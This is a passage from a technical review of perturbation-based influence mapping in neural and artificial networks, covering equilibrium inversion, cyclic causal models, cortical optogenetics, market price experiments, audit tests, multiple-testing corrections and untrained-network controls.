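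The method also loses some of the protection of random assignment because it relies on the network's natural activity as well as the assigned perturbations. An unrecorded neuron with persistent activity can therefore bias the result. In response to reviewers, the researchers added simulations with nonlinear dynamics and with errors in the assumed stimulation targets. Perturbation still improved the estimates in the nonlinear case, and the researchers could sometimes roughly recover the connections when the assumed targets were wrong. The reviewers also asked about noise that is correlated over time, which these simulations didn't cover. All the results come from simulations in arbitrary units, so the tenfold saving is not a prediction for real experiments.

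Independent work supports perturbing a network instead of only fitting a model to its activity. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis and colleagues built two networks with very different connections but similar observable activity. A model fitted to recordings of such activity could have the wrong connections and still look accurate. *A Framework for Closed-Loop All-Optical Control of Cortex-Wide Neural Dynamics*, a conference abstract, reports that a linear model accurately predicted how activity across the cortex responded to local perturbations. This is encouraging for the assumption of linearity in maps between brain regions, but single neurons may behave less linearly.

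### Perturbations with little effect on the computation

A perturbation can change many units without affecting what the network computes. Dinc and colleagues demonstrated this with a recurrent network trained to remember the latest pulse on each of two inputs, which gives it four memory states. Each memory variable was a weighted sum of all the neurons' activities:

κ = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_N r_N)/N

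Here rᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and nᵢ is its encoding weight, which determines how much the neuron contributes to the memory. A separate set of weights determines how strongly the memory drives each neuron.

Dinc and colleagues added 100 "redundant" neurons, whose activity followed the memory but whose encoding weights were zero. They then added strong random connections within and between the redundant neurons and the original "coding" neurons. Perturbing the coding neurons switched the memory state, but perturbing the redundant neurons left it unchanged, despite their many connections to the coding neurons. The random connections affected activity in ways that had no consistent relationship to the encoding weights, so they changed the weighted sum very little. Dinc and colleagues note that much stronger random connections could have overwhelmed the memory.

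In this network, a one-step map between neurons would correctly show that redundant neurons influence coding neurons, and a map with the memory variable as its target would correctly show that they have almost no influence on it. The experimenter therefore has to choose the target to suit the question. A large entry in a map between units is weak evidence that the source unit matters for the computation.

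Dinc and colleagues put the redundant neurons in by hand, so these neurons show that such a case can exist, but not that it is common. In networks trained on a similar task, they found few neurons, if any, that followed the memory without contributing to it. They predict that in the brain, too, only a small number of directions of perturbation affect behaviour, but testing this would require precise control of thousands of individual neurons.

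Hawes and Nolan found a related mismatch in their trained networks. They could predictably move the agent's stopping place by changing less than 2% of the neurons if they chose those neurons by their measured effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups if they chose neurons by their contribution to the network's main patterns of activity. Holding constant a pattern that accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in activity reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%.

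Random perturbations can miss effects of this kind because they rarely line up with the few directions that produce them. Suppose a memory variable depends on 1,000 neurons whose encoding weights follow a normal distribution. Changing every neuron by the same amount, with signs that match the encoding weights, moves the variable about 25 times as far as a typical random pattern. Random patterns may therefore never switch the memory, in which case late readings would show no influence from any neuron. The experimenter can still use random patterns to estimate each neuron's small immediate effect on the memory variable, then perturb all the neurons together with the signs of those estimates. If the estimates are right, this perturbation should switch the memory at a much smaller size than a random one.

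## Networks that settle into an equilibrium

If a perturbation stays on until the network stops changing, the final reading contains the effects of every loop at once. Suppose the experimenter adds a constant input, u, to a linear network, and let x be the resulting change in each unit's activity. The network has settled when another step leaves x unchanged:

x = Wx + u

Moving Wx to the other side gives (I − W)x = u, and therefore:

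x = (I − W)⁻¹u

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. Each column of (I − W)⁻¹ is the settled response to an input of size 1 at one source, so the whole matrix maps total influence.

If two units excite each other with weights of 0.5 and the experimenter adds an input of 1 to the first, then x₁ = 0.5x₂ + 1 and x₂ = 0.5x₁, which gives x₁ = 1.333 and x₂ = 0.667. The first unit rises by more than its input because it also receives feedback from the second. If the experimenter clamps the first unit at 1 instead, feedback can't change it, and the second unit settles at 0.5. The two procedures agree once the experimenter divides the second unit's change by the first unit's change, since 0.667/1.333 = 0.5/1 = 0.5.

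The formula gives an answer even for a network that never settles. A unit that excites itself with a weight of 2 has a formal response of 1/(1 − 2) = −1, but its activity grows without limit. Whether a network settles depends on the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which W multiplies each mode. If the units update in steps, every eigenvalue must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. If they adjust continuously and at the same speed, only the real part of each eigenvalue has to be below 1.

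### Recovering direct influences

The experimenter can work backwards from the settled responses to the weights. If T is the measured table of responses, then T = (I − W)⁻¹, and so:

W = I − T⁻¹

For the pair above, T has 1.333 on the diagonal and 0.667 elsewhere. Its inverse has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, which gives the correct weights of 0.5 and no self-connections.

This requires perturbing and recording every unit, including each source's own response. The experimenter can still perturb all the units together by holding an independent random input to each one until the network settles, then estimating T by least squares. If a light delivers twice the assumed input to a unit, it doubles that unit's column of T and halves its row of T⁻¹. Dividing each row of T⁻¹ by its diagonal entry corrects this if no unit feeds itself directly.

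Inversion spreads measurement errors. Suppose the experimenter measures the first unit's effect on the second as 0.767 instead of 0.667 and gets the other three entries right. The estimated weights between the units are then 0.605 and 0.526 instead of 0.5, and both units appear to inhibit themselves with a weight of 0.053. In general, an error along a mode with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by (1 − λ)². If inhibition reduces the response to an input pattern tenfold, λ is −9 and the error is multiplied by 100. Strong inhibition therefore makes the weights hard to recover, because it leaves little response to measure.

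Averaging responses over inputs before inverting biases the estimated weights if the effective weights vary between inputs. Suppose a unit's effective self-connection is 0 on half the inputs and 0.8 on the rest. Its settled responses are 1 and 5, which average 3. Inverting 3 gives a weight of 0.67, but the true average is 0.4.

### Linear cyclic causal models

*Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows what clamping experiments can reveal about a linear system with loops and unrecorded causes. In the model, each variable equals a weighted sum of the others plus a disturbance that stays constant while the system settles. The experimenter clamps some variables at random values, waits for the system to settle, and records the rest. Random clamping again prevents bias from unrecorded common causes.

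Two experiments that each clamp one unit can show what would happen if the experimenter clamped both. Suppose clamping unit 1 at 1 raises unit 2 by 0.5 and unit 3 by 0.4, while clamping unit 2 at 1 raises unit 1 by 0.5 and unit 3 by 0.5. Let a and b be the effects of units 1 and 2 on unit 3 when both are clamped. Adding up the paths to unit 3, as before, gives:

a + 0.5b = 0.4

0.5a + b = 0.5

The solution is a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, which are the direct influences in a network of three units. In larger networks, the experimenter repeats the step until only the target is free. The equations have no unique solution if the effects of units 1 and 2 on each other multiply to exactly 1, and Hyttinen and colleagues assume that this does not happen.

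Unrecorded units in the middle of a path have a different effect from unrecorded common causes. In one of the paper's examples, unit 1 affects unit 2 directly with a weight of −0.7, and also through unit 3 with weights of −0.8 and 0.8. If unit 3 is unrecorded, the direct influence of unit 1 on unit 2 appears to be −0.7 − 0.64 = −1.34. This correctly measures the effect that passes through no other recorded unit, but it isn't the weight of a connection. The map without unit 3 also has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, although the full network is stable, so a map that looks unstable can be a sign of missing units.

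Clamping at equilibrium can't reveal self-connections either. A unit with a self-connection of 0.5 and an incoming weight of 0.2 settles at the same level as a unit with no self-connection and an incoming weight of 0.4, though the two approach that level differently. An additive input of known strength distinguishes them, because the first unit responds to it twice as strongly.

Other methods require less precise control. *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) allows "soft" interventions as well as clamping. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) uses additive perturbations, and the experimenter doesn't know which units they affect or how strongly. If the perturbations of different units are independent, switching between experimental settings changes the variances of the units' inputs but not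 their covariances. The method looks for the one set of weights that fits this rule in every setting. It generally needs at least three settings, one of which can be unperturbed activity. The method could suit optogenetics, where the effective strength of the light is often uncertain, though the paper applies it to cell signalling and financial data.

In *Latent Causal Diffusions for Single-Cell Perturbation Modeling*, Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover direct effects between genes in a similar way. They assume the cells are in equilibrium and fit a model of how gene activity changes over time, modelling measurement noise separately. They then compare the initial push from each perturbation with the state where the modelled genes settle. This provably identifies the direct effects if the dynamics are linear, and gives a linear approximation otherwise.

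### Feedback that reverses a sign

Feedback can make a population's activity fall when the experimenter excites it. Take an excitatory population, E, and an inhibitory one, I. E excites itself and I with weights of 2, while I inhibits E with a weight of 2 and itself with a weight of 0.5. The settled responses are:

| One unit of extra input to | Change in E | Change in I |
|---|---|---|
| E | +0.6 | +0.8 |
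| I | −0.8 | −0.4 |

In the second row, the extra input excites I, which suppresses E. But E supplies much of I's excitation, so when E falls by 0.8, I loses 1.6 of input. It gains 1 from the experimenter and 0.2 from weaker self-inhibition, so it ends up 0.4 lower. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical effect. In this two-population model, it occurs whenever E's self-excitation exceeds 1, which means that E's activity would keep growing without inhibition.

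The sign of the measured effect also depends on when I is read. If both populations adjust continuously with the same time constant, I first rises by about 0.3, then drops below its starting level after about 1.2 time constants. The input would therefore appear to excite I in an early reading and suppress it in a late one.

Adding up paths one at a time doesn't work for this network. Its eigenvalues have a real part of 0.75, so it settles in continuous time, but their absolute value is 1.73, so the sum I + W + W² + … doesn't converge. The inverse, (I − W)⁻¹, still exists and gives the correct answer. *Exact linear theory of perturbation response* (Chau, Miller and Palmigiano, 2024) demonstrates the problem in a model of visual cortex whose largest eigenvalue has an absolute value of 1.8. A sum of paths up to three steps long was far from the simulated response, while the exact inverse matched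 it almost perfectly.

Clamping is also riskier here than adding input. If the experimenter clamps I, it can no longer restrain E, and E's activity grows until something outside the linear model stops it. The algebra of Hyttinen and colleagues still gives an equilibrium for this experiment, but no real network would settle at it.

Applying the same input to every inhibitory neuron can fail to show which neurons stabilise a circuit. *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing* (2026) fitted models with three inhibitory cell types to recordings from mouse visual cortex. Exciting all inhibitory neurons equally lowered their mean activity, as in the two-population example. But exciting one cell type uniformly did not always lower that type's mean activity, even when the circuit needed that type to stay stable. Perturbations had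 to vary across space to reveal the type's stabilising role. A likely reason is that some instabilities raise activity in some places and lower it in others, so a uniform input barely drives them.

A paradoxical drop isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it. *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* attributes the drop to strong coupling between populations, but leaves open whether a model based on neurons' accelerating response to input could explain the same data.

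### Small effects that add up

Entries that look negligible in a pairwise map can add up to a large collective effect. Suppose 1,000 source units drive a shared inhibitory signal equal to their mean activity, and every target subtracts that signal. Raising one source by 1 lowers each target by only 0.001, but raising all 1,000 by 1 lowers each target by 1.

Additivity holds exactly in this example, since the 1,000 entries in a target's row add up to −1. The experimenter misses this combined effect only by dropping small entries, as compressed sensing does, or if noise hides them. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating an influence of −0.001 to within a quarter of its value would take about 160,000 runs, even with balanced patterns of ±1. Raising all the sources together reveals the combined effect in a few runs.

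Random changes of ±1 typically move the shared inhibition by only about 0.03, because the effects of the raised and lowered units nearly cancel. It is therefore worth adding some runs that move whole groups of units in the same direction, by a small amount to avoid nonlinearity.

The excitatory–inhibitory pair shows the same contrast. Suppose E consists of 1,000 evenly connected neurons. One unit of extra input to a single neuron raises that neuron's activity by about 1 and lowers that of each other excitatory neuron by 0.0004, or 0.4 in total. The same input to every excitatory neuron raises each one's activity by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A map made by perturbing one neuron at a time would show mostly suppression between excitatory neurons, even though exciting them all together raises their activity.

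### Shifts of operating point

In the examples so far, the weights stay the same however many units the experimenter perturbs, but a shift of operating point changes the influences. Suppose a target with a rectifier has a total input of 0.5, including input from an excitatory source with a weight of 0.3. If the experimenter raises the 1,000 inhibiting sources by 1, the target's input falls to −0.5 and its output to zero. Raising the excitatory source by 1 now has no effect on the output, because it only brings the input up to −0.2, which is still below the threshold.

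Two measurements of one source's influence distinguish the two cases, one with the rest of the group at its normal level and one with it raised. A purely additive collective effect lowers the target equally in both measurements, so the source's influence stays the same. If the influence differs, the group has shifted the operating point.

In recurrent networks, a shift in which neurons are active changes every path at once. *State-dependent filtering as a mechanism toward visual robustness* shows this in a model of visual cortex built from rectified neurons, where the set of active neurons determines which connections have an effect.

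Changes in gain, the amount by which a neuron's activity changes for a given change in input, have a similar effect. Halving every neuron's gain halves the effective weights. In the excitatory–inhibitory example, if a single excitatory neuron is directly changed by 1, the total response of the other excitatory neurons is then +0.25 instead of −0.4. The average influence between excitatory neurons has gone from negative to positive without any change in the synapses.

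### Influence in the visual cortex

Chettih and Harvey activated single excitatory neurons in mice and found that this mostly suppressed neighbouring neurons, especially those with similar visual preferences to the activated neuron. The stronger suppression of similar neurons was surprising because excitatory neurons with similar preferences tend to have stronger excitatory connections with each other. Neurons within about 70 micrometres of the activated neuron were excited on average, and suppression was strongest at about 110 micrometres.

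Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, used the inverse matrix to find which circuits could produce this. Their simplest model has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory one. Connections from excitatory populations have a strength of J to excitatory populations and αJ to the inhibitory one. With inhibitory connections of strength 2J, the influence of one excitatory population on the other is:

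[J + 2J²(1 − α)] / [1 + 4J²(α − 1)]

At J = 0.5 and α = 1, the influence is 0.5, the same as the direct weight, because the indirect excitatory and inhibitory effects cancel. A match between influence and direct weight is therefore weak evidence that feedback is weak. At α = 3, the influence is −0.17, although the direct weight is still +0.5. Strengthening only the inhibitory connections shrank the influence but never made it negative. Reversing the sign required strong excitation of the inhibitory population.

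They then simulated networks of 400 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons with realistic visual preferences. Pairs with moderately similar responses suppressed each other, and the suppression grew with similarity, but the rare pairs with very similar responses excited each other. The excitation appeared early and the suppression built up later, as expected if excitation comes from direct connections and suppression from paths through inhibitory neurons. With sparser wiring, directly connected pairs mostly showed excitation and unconnected pairs mostly showed suppression, so an experiment that sampled mostly connected pairs would underestimate the suppression. The model in *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks*, which learned its inhibitory connections from stimuli, also reproduced the suppression between similar neurons.

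Chau and colleagues extended this approach to networks in which connections depend on distance as well as visual preference. They chose a mathematical form for the decline with distance that fits measured connections and allows an exact inverse. In their model, activating one excitatory neuron suppresses the others on average only if:

w_EI × w_IE > w_EE × (w_II + 1)

The weights are absolute strengths, written with the target's letter first. In the earlier example the inequality is 4 > 3, which is why the activity of the other excitatory neurons fell. The model also explains how excitation can reach only 70 micrometres when excitatory connections spread over 100 to 125 micrometres. For this to happen, the path from excitatory to inhibitory neurons and back must be considerably stronger than the minimum needed for any suppression.

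Activating ten neurons with similar preferences favoured other neurons with those preferences, instead of suppressing them most, as activating a single neuron did. Chau and colleagues point out that the mice saw moving gratings in the single-neuron experiment and a grey screen in the group experiment. Without a strong stimulus, neurons fire less and may have lower gain, which in the model can reverse the dependence on visual preference. If this explains the difference, the two experiments measured the same circuit at different operating points.

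Two later experiments bear on this account. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* found that activating single neurons in resting mice without a visual stimulus caused rapid, widespread excitation. This fits the prediction of weaker suppression at low gain, although the fast recordings may also have caught early excitation before inhibition built up. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* found that the effect on neurons with similar preferences reversed with the size of the activated group. Background gain can't explain that reversal, because none of the stimulation involved visual input. A linear network can't easily explain it either, because enlarging a group of similar neurons should mainly scale up the same response. The number of neurons perturbed together probably shifts the operating point by itself.

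Suppression of neighbours is nevertheless a common finding. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* found it among neurons that prefer the same sound frequency. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* found net inhibition within the stimulated visual area but net excitation among responding neurons in downstream areas. The sign of the average influence therefore depends on the choice of targets, as well as on the stimulus and group size.

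### Price experiments in markets

Economists face the same problem when they experiment in a market, because people affect each other through prices. Hyttinen and colleagues use supply and demand as an example of a loop. Each affects the other after a short delay, but sales figures usually cover such long periods that the effects appear simultaneous.

Suppose an advertisement makes each buyer purchase 1 more unit of a product at a given price. Each rise of 1 in the price makes buyers purchase 2 fewer units and sellers, who are equally numerous, supply 3 more. If every buyer sees the advertisement, the price rises by p until supply meets demand:

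1 − 2p = 3p

The price rises by 0.2 and purchases by only 0.6. If an experiment showed the advertisement to a random half of the buyers, purchases would differ by 1 between the two groups, because both face the same higher price. This difference correctly estimates the direct effect but overstates the effect of advertising to everyone. The price acts like the shared inhibition in the excitatory–inhibitory example, where a direct effect of 1 also shrank to 0.6.

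Small random price changes can provide the missing information. The experimenter gives each buyer and seller a slightly higher or lower price, independently of the others. These changes average out across a large market and hardly move the general price, so comparing people with higher and lower prices gives the slopes of −2 and 3. Combining the slopes with the direct effect of 1 gives the total effect of 0.6, without advertising to everyone. Wager and Xu developed this kind of experiment in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* to predict what would happen if a platform changed its payments to all suppliers. Munro, Kuang and Wager, in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, use small price changes to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through prices.

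Several of the assumptions carry over to neural networks. The perturbations have to be random, small enough for a linear response, and balanced enough to leave the equilibrium in place. The system also has to settle before the experimenter measures it. The assumption that people affect each other only through the price is much harder to meet. It could hold for neurons that interact mainly through one pool of inhibition, if the experimenter can record that pool and measure how it responds. If neurons also have specific connections with each other, a single shared signal can't account for all their effects, and the experimenter has to estimate the full matrix.

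## Checking an influence map

The standard errors of a finished map show how much its entries would vary if the experimenter repeated the same experiment. They don't reveal aliasing or saturation, which would distort the repeat in the same way. Finding these errors takes separate tests, which look for failures of the four conditions for a valid map: independent assignment, no uncontrolled influence among the perturbed units, additivity, and no carry-over between runs. The table lists the tests in a sensible order, starting with those that can use existing data:

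| Test | Condition it checks | Sign of failure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate the perturbations that units received | Independent assignment | Correlations well above chance | Unrecorded perturbations, aliasing with interactions |
| Include shams and targets that can't respond | Independent assignment, no carry-over | More nonzero entries than chance produces | Saturation and interactions |
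| Perturb a random sample of sources one at a time | Additivity, no influence among perturbed units | Estimates differ by more than their errors | Errors common to both methods |
| Halve the amplitude | Additivity | Influence per unit of perturbation changes | Interactions that are the same at every size |
| Change the fraction of units perturbed | Additivity | Entries drift with the fraction | Interactions that cancel in the sum |
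| Reverse every sign | Additivity | Responses aren't equal and opposite | Symmetric saturation, three-way interactions |
| Predict new joint patterns | Additivity, missing sources | Errors larger than the noise | Influence credited to the wrong unit |

### Tests on existing data

If the perturbations have independent random signs, the correlation between any two units' perturbations will typically be about 1/√N over N runs. With 1,000 units and 10,000 runs, that is 0.01, and the largest of the 499,500 correlations should be about 0.05. A correlation of 0.2 would indicate a fault. These correlations should be calculated from the perturbations the units actually received, which can differ from the planned ones because of failed light pulses or limits on activity.

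Pairwise correlations between the units' perturbations can be small even when the patterns can't be used to separate the units' effects, for example when every run perturbs the same number of units. If each run perturbs exactly 50 of the 1,000 units, each correlation is only −0.001, but the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is zero. With independent patterns, the smallest eigenvalue in this example would be about 0.47.

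An experimenter can check the map using targets that can't respond to the perturbation, such as units in a layer before the source or, in a language model that reads from left to right, units at earlier words. The experimenter can also relate each target's activity to the perturbation pattern in the next run, which can't have affected it, and to the pattern in the previous run, which affects it only if effects carry over between runs.

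In a sham run, the experimenter goes through the whole procedure without changing the source. *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex* describes a biological version, in which researchers also aimed the laser at 5 to 10 cells per session that lacked the light-sensitive protein. To find out how far the stimulation reached, they aimed the laser at points beside a neuron, spaced 12.5 micrometres apart. Most neurons responded only when the laser was within 12.5 micrometres, so they left out all targets within 25 micrometres of the stimulated cell.

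### Tests that need new runs

Perturbing one source unit alone fills a whole column of the map, so the experimenter should sample sources rather than single entries. If a tenth of the columns are wrong, a random sample of 30 sources has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong column. Checking only the largest entries would be misleading, because some are large only because of noise and would shrink in a repeat. The new runs should also record the other source units, because if perturbing one source changes another before the reading is taken, the two can't be treated as separate sources.

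Halving the amplitude doubles the error from noise, so this test can take four times as many runs to reach the same precision. In living tissue, a related check is to vary the laser power. Triplett and colleagues randomly switched between at least three powers, and their program rejected any apparent connection whose inferred spikes became less frequent as the power rose.

Changing the fraction of units perturbed helps interpret the amplitude test. Perturbing a quarter of the units at full amplitude gives the same joint length as perturbing all of them at half amplitude. If both changes shift an entry by the same amount, joint length is probably the cause. If only halving the amplitude shifts it, the change to each unit is probably too large. If a map is explicitly an average at one fraction, it isn't an error for its entries to change with the fraction, but the map then applies only at that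 fraction.

The sign test, with each pattern and its reverse on the same input, isn't possible with light that can only excite neurons.

Predicting the responses to new joint patterns tests many entries in the map at once. Triplett and colleagues used this test to check for an effect of PV neurons inhibiting each other. Stimulating ten together could silence some of them and produce consistently smaller currents than predicted. They saw no such pattern, and no sign that the program had missed strong, reliable connections. Two older algorithms made worse predictions in all 14 experiments. In simulations with frequent spontaneous currents, one of these algorithms became less accurate as data accumulated because it misidentified those currents as connections.

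Noise limits how well any map can predict. If noise accounts for 30% of the variance in the responses, even a perfect map reaches an R² of only 0.7. A map can also predict well but divide influence wrongly between units that always receive the same perturbation. The new patterns should therefore include some of a different kind, such as raising a group of units together. Raising a group together also reveals collective effects too small to see in single entries of the map.

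### A worked audit

The following numbers are invented. They show three estimates of one entry, each with a standard error of 0.03:

| Perturbation | Estimated influence |
|---|---|
| All sources, full amplitude | 0.40 |
| All sources, half amplitude | 0.62 |
| This source alone, full amplitude | 0.65 |

The difference between two of these estimates has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042. The gap between 0.40 and 0.62 is about five times this error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 0.62 and 0.65 is smaller than the error.

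Perturbing this source alone at full amplitude gives 0.65, so that amplitude isn't too large for the source by itself. The estimate falls to 0.40 only when the other sources also change by the full amount, and it mostly recovers, to 0.62, when all the changes are halved. This suggests that the combined changes saturate the target or a unit on the path to it, pushing it beyond the range where it responds proportionally. If the error grows with the square of the amplitude, the two joint estimates imply an influence of (4 × 0.62 − 0.40)/3 ≈ 0.69 for very small perturbations. This value has a standard error of about 0.04, so it agrees with the 0.65 from perturbing the source alone.

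Linear feedback can't explain the results, because it would give the same influence at both amplitudes, but feedback with a threshold could. For example, the target might excite a unit that inhibits the target in return. That unit might stay inactive under weak or single perturbations, but become active when strong joint perturbations raise the target's activity, and cancel part of the source's effect.

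The experimenter can separate the two explanations by repeating the joint runs at full amplitude while holding the inhibitory unit at its unperturbed activity. The cause is saturation if the estimate stays near 0.40 and feedback if it rises to about 0.65, while a value in between suggests both. If the responsible unit is unknown, the experimenter can hold every unit except the sources and the target. This also blocks ordinary indirect effects, so the experimenter needs to repeat the one-at-a-time runs under the same conditions for comparison. Such clamping is rarely possible in a living circuit, where the closest substitute is to read the target before feedback can return.

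### Testing many entries

A map from 1,000 sources to 1,000 targets has a million entries. An entry's p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero if the source has no influence on the target. If no source influences any target, accepting every entry with a p-value below 0.05 gives about 50,000 false positives. False positives can also outnumber real influences when some exist. If 10,000 entries are real and the test detects 80% of them, the map contains about 8,000 real influences and 49,500 false ones.

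The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00000005 here. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole map below 5%. An estimate then has to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2, so detecting an influence of the same size takes nearly eight times as many runs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the share of accepted entries that are false, here to at most 5% on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/1,000,000, where i is its position in the list. It then accepts that entry and all those before it. If it accepts 8,000 entries, the threshold is 0.0004.

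This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent. With simultaneous perturbation, all entries come from the same runs, so their errors may depend on each other in other ways. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence, but for a million entries its thresholds are about 14 times smaller. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses it for a map of 80 neurons, where testing each of the 6,320 possible directed connections at 5% would give about 316 false positives. The paper allows a false share of 10% because the map is meant to suggest hypotheses.

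Another way to set a threshold is to shuffle the perturbation patterns between runs. After each shuffle, the experimenter refits the map and records its largest entry, measured in standard errors. An entry in the original map that exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant at the 5% level, corrected for the number of entries tested. Moving each run's pattern as a whole preserves the dependence between targets. If the runs are in blocks, the experimenter has to shuffle only within each block.

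The study of auditory and parietal cortex used shuffled trials without such a correction. It counted a pair of neurons as influenced if the estimate was higher or lower than 99% of the shuffled values. For the main group of target neurons in auditory cortex, this gave 9,690 positive and 2,321 negative influences among 125,496 pairs. Chance would produce about 1,255 in each direction, so as many as half of the negative influences could be false. But the negatively influenced neurons were closer to the stimulated cell than the average neuron was, which chance wouldn't explain. The data are therefore better evidence for the overall spatial pattern than for any single negative influence.

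These corrections deal only with chance. With enough runs, a biased entry will pass any significance threshold, and so will a real influence too small to matter. A map of an artificial network should therefore also apply a minimum effect size.

### A case with known computations

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, applied several of these checks to a method for mapping the effects of groups of units. The method produces a directed simplicial complex, which extends a graph by adding triangles and larger shapes, called simplices, to the arrows between pairs of units. Each added simplex means that suppressing a group of units together changes another unit. The test networks had only seven or eight hidden units and sorted points on a plane into four quadrants.

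Setting a group of units to zero can create a state that no input produces. Bleher instead changes the input until the units in the group reach zero, so every state along the way is one that some input produces. The method lowers the units at equal rates where possible and changes the input no more than necessary.

Moving the input, however, changes what an arrow means, because it affects every unit that depends on the input. In one handcrafted network, four of the ten arrows for each quadrant ran from a later layer to an earlier one, and two connected units in the same layer. An influence map with such entries would fail the test with targets that can't respond. Instead, these arrows show which units change together as the input moves.

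In that network, each first-layer unit detects the sign of one coordinate, and each second-layer unit combines two signs to detect a quadrant. The arrows that appeared earliest during suppression connected the quadrant's unit to the two correct sign detectors. The maps for the four quadrants also matched after relabelling, as the network's symmetry requires. But no triangle showed the two signs acting together, because the method tests a group only if arrows already connect its members. The method also doesn't compare a group's effect with its members' separate effects, which the pairwise removals in language models did, so a triangle isn't evidence of an interaction.

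Bleher then compared the handcrafted networks' maps with three graph-based methods, one of them in two versions. These methods look for the connections that a network's output depends on. They can represent only arrows that follow a direct connection, and these arrows made up between a third and a half of each map. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the graph-based method kept all of them. This supports those arrows but leaves the other arrows and all the larger shapes unchecked.

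In the handcrafted networks, the minimum effect size mattered more than the correction for multiple tests. The maps contained 28 to 90 arrows and larger shapes without a minimum, compared with 6 to 16 for any minimum between 0.1% and 20% of the target's usual variation. All the corrections gave the same maps. The correction did matter in the trained networks, where one map had 24 arrows and 196 larger shapes without correction, but 18 arrows and 62 larger shapes with Bonferroni.

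The trained networks had larger maps than the handcrafted ones, which might suggest that training creates complex group effects. Bleher tested this by mapping untrained networks with random weights on the same inputs. The table gives the total number of simplices, including the eight single units, for one of the two architectures:

| Quadrant | Trained | Untrained, three random starts |
|---|---|---|
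| 1 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 2 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| 3 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 4 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

Five of the twelve untrained maps were larger than the trained map for the same quadrant. In the other architecture, all twelve were smaller, though the largest had 327 simplices, compared with 346 in the trained map. Bleher concludes that the size and dimension of a map don't show that its structure was learned.

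### Why an untrained control matters

An untrained network can pass every test in the audit, because its random weights transmit signals between units and a careful experiment will correctly map the resulting influences. Any claim that training produced a pattern in the map therefore needs an untrained network as a control.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces this kind of error with a randomly initialised language model, where some activation patterns correlate with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for multiple tests should remove those correlations. According to the paper, effects that are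 large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network are harder to deal with.

Several methods give similar results for trained and untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar interpretability scores for features from trained and randomised language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a simple readout predicted the drug-likeness of molecules about equally well from a trained network (0.586) and an untrained one (0.581). Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had an effect that the readout didn't detect.

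Other measurements do separate trained networks from randomly initialised ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable features in three language models. None of the 175 candidate features reached the detection threshold in randomly initialised copies of two of the models, and only 11 did in such a copy of the third. The result can also depend on the measurement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that partly randomised feature dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, but a dictionary with one part frozen did markedly worse when researchers used it to control a model's behaviour.

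To check an influence map, the experimenter should repeat the whole analysis on several untrained networks, with the same inputs, perturbation patterns and thresholds. One network is too few, as the range from 8 to 419 in Bleher's results shows. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so three networks can't give a value below 0.25, and a value below 0.05 needs at least 20. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether the pattern depends on what that block learned.

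Units in independently initialised networks don't correspond to each other, so the experimenter has to compare the networks' influence maps using summaries, such as the share of total influence in the strongest 1% of entries. If the developers saved the trained network's starting weights, the experimenter can also compare its maps from before and after training entry by entry.
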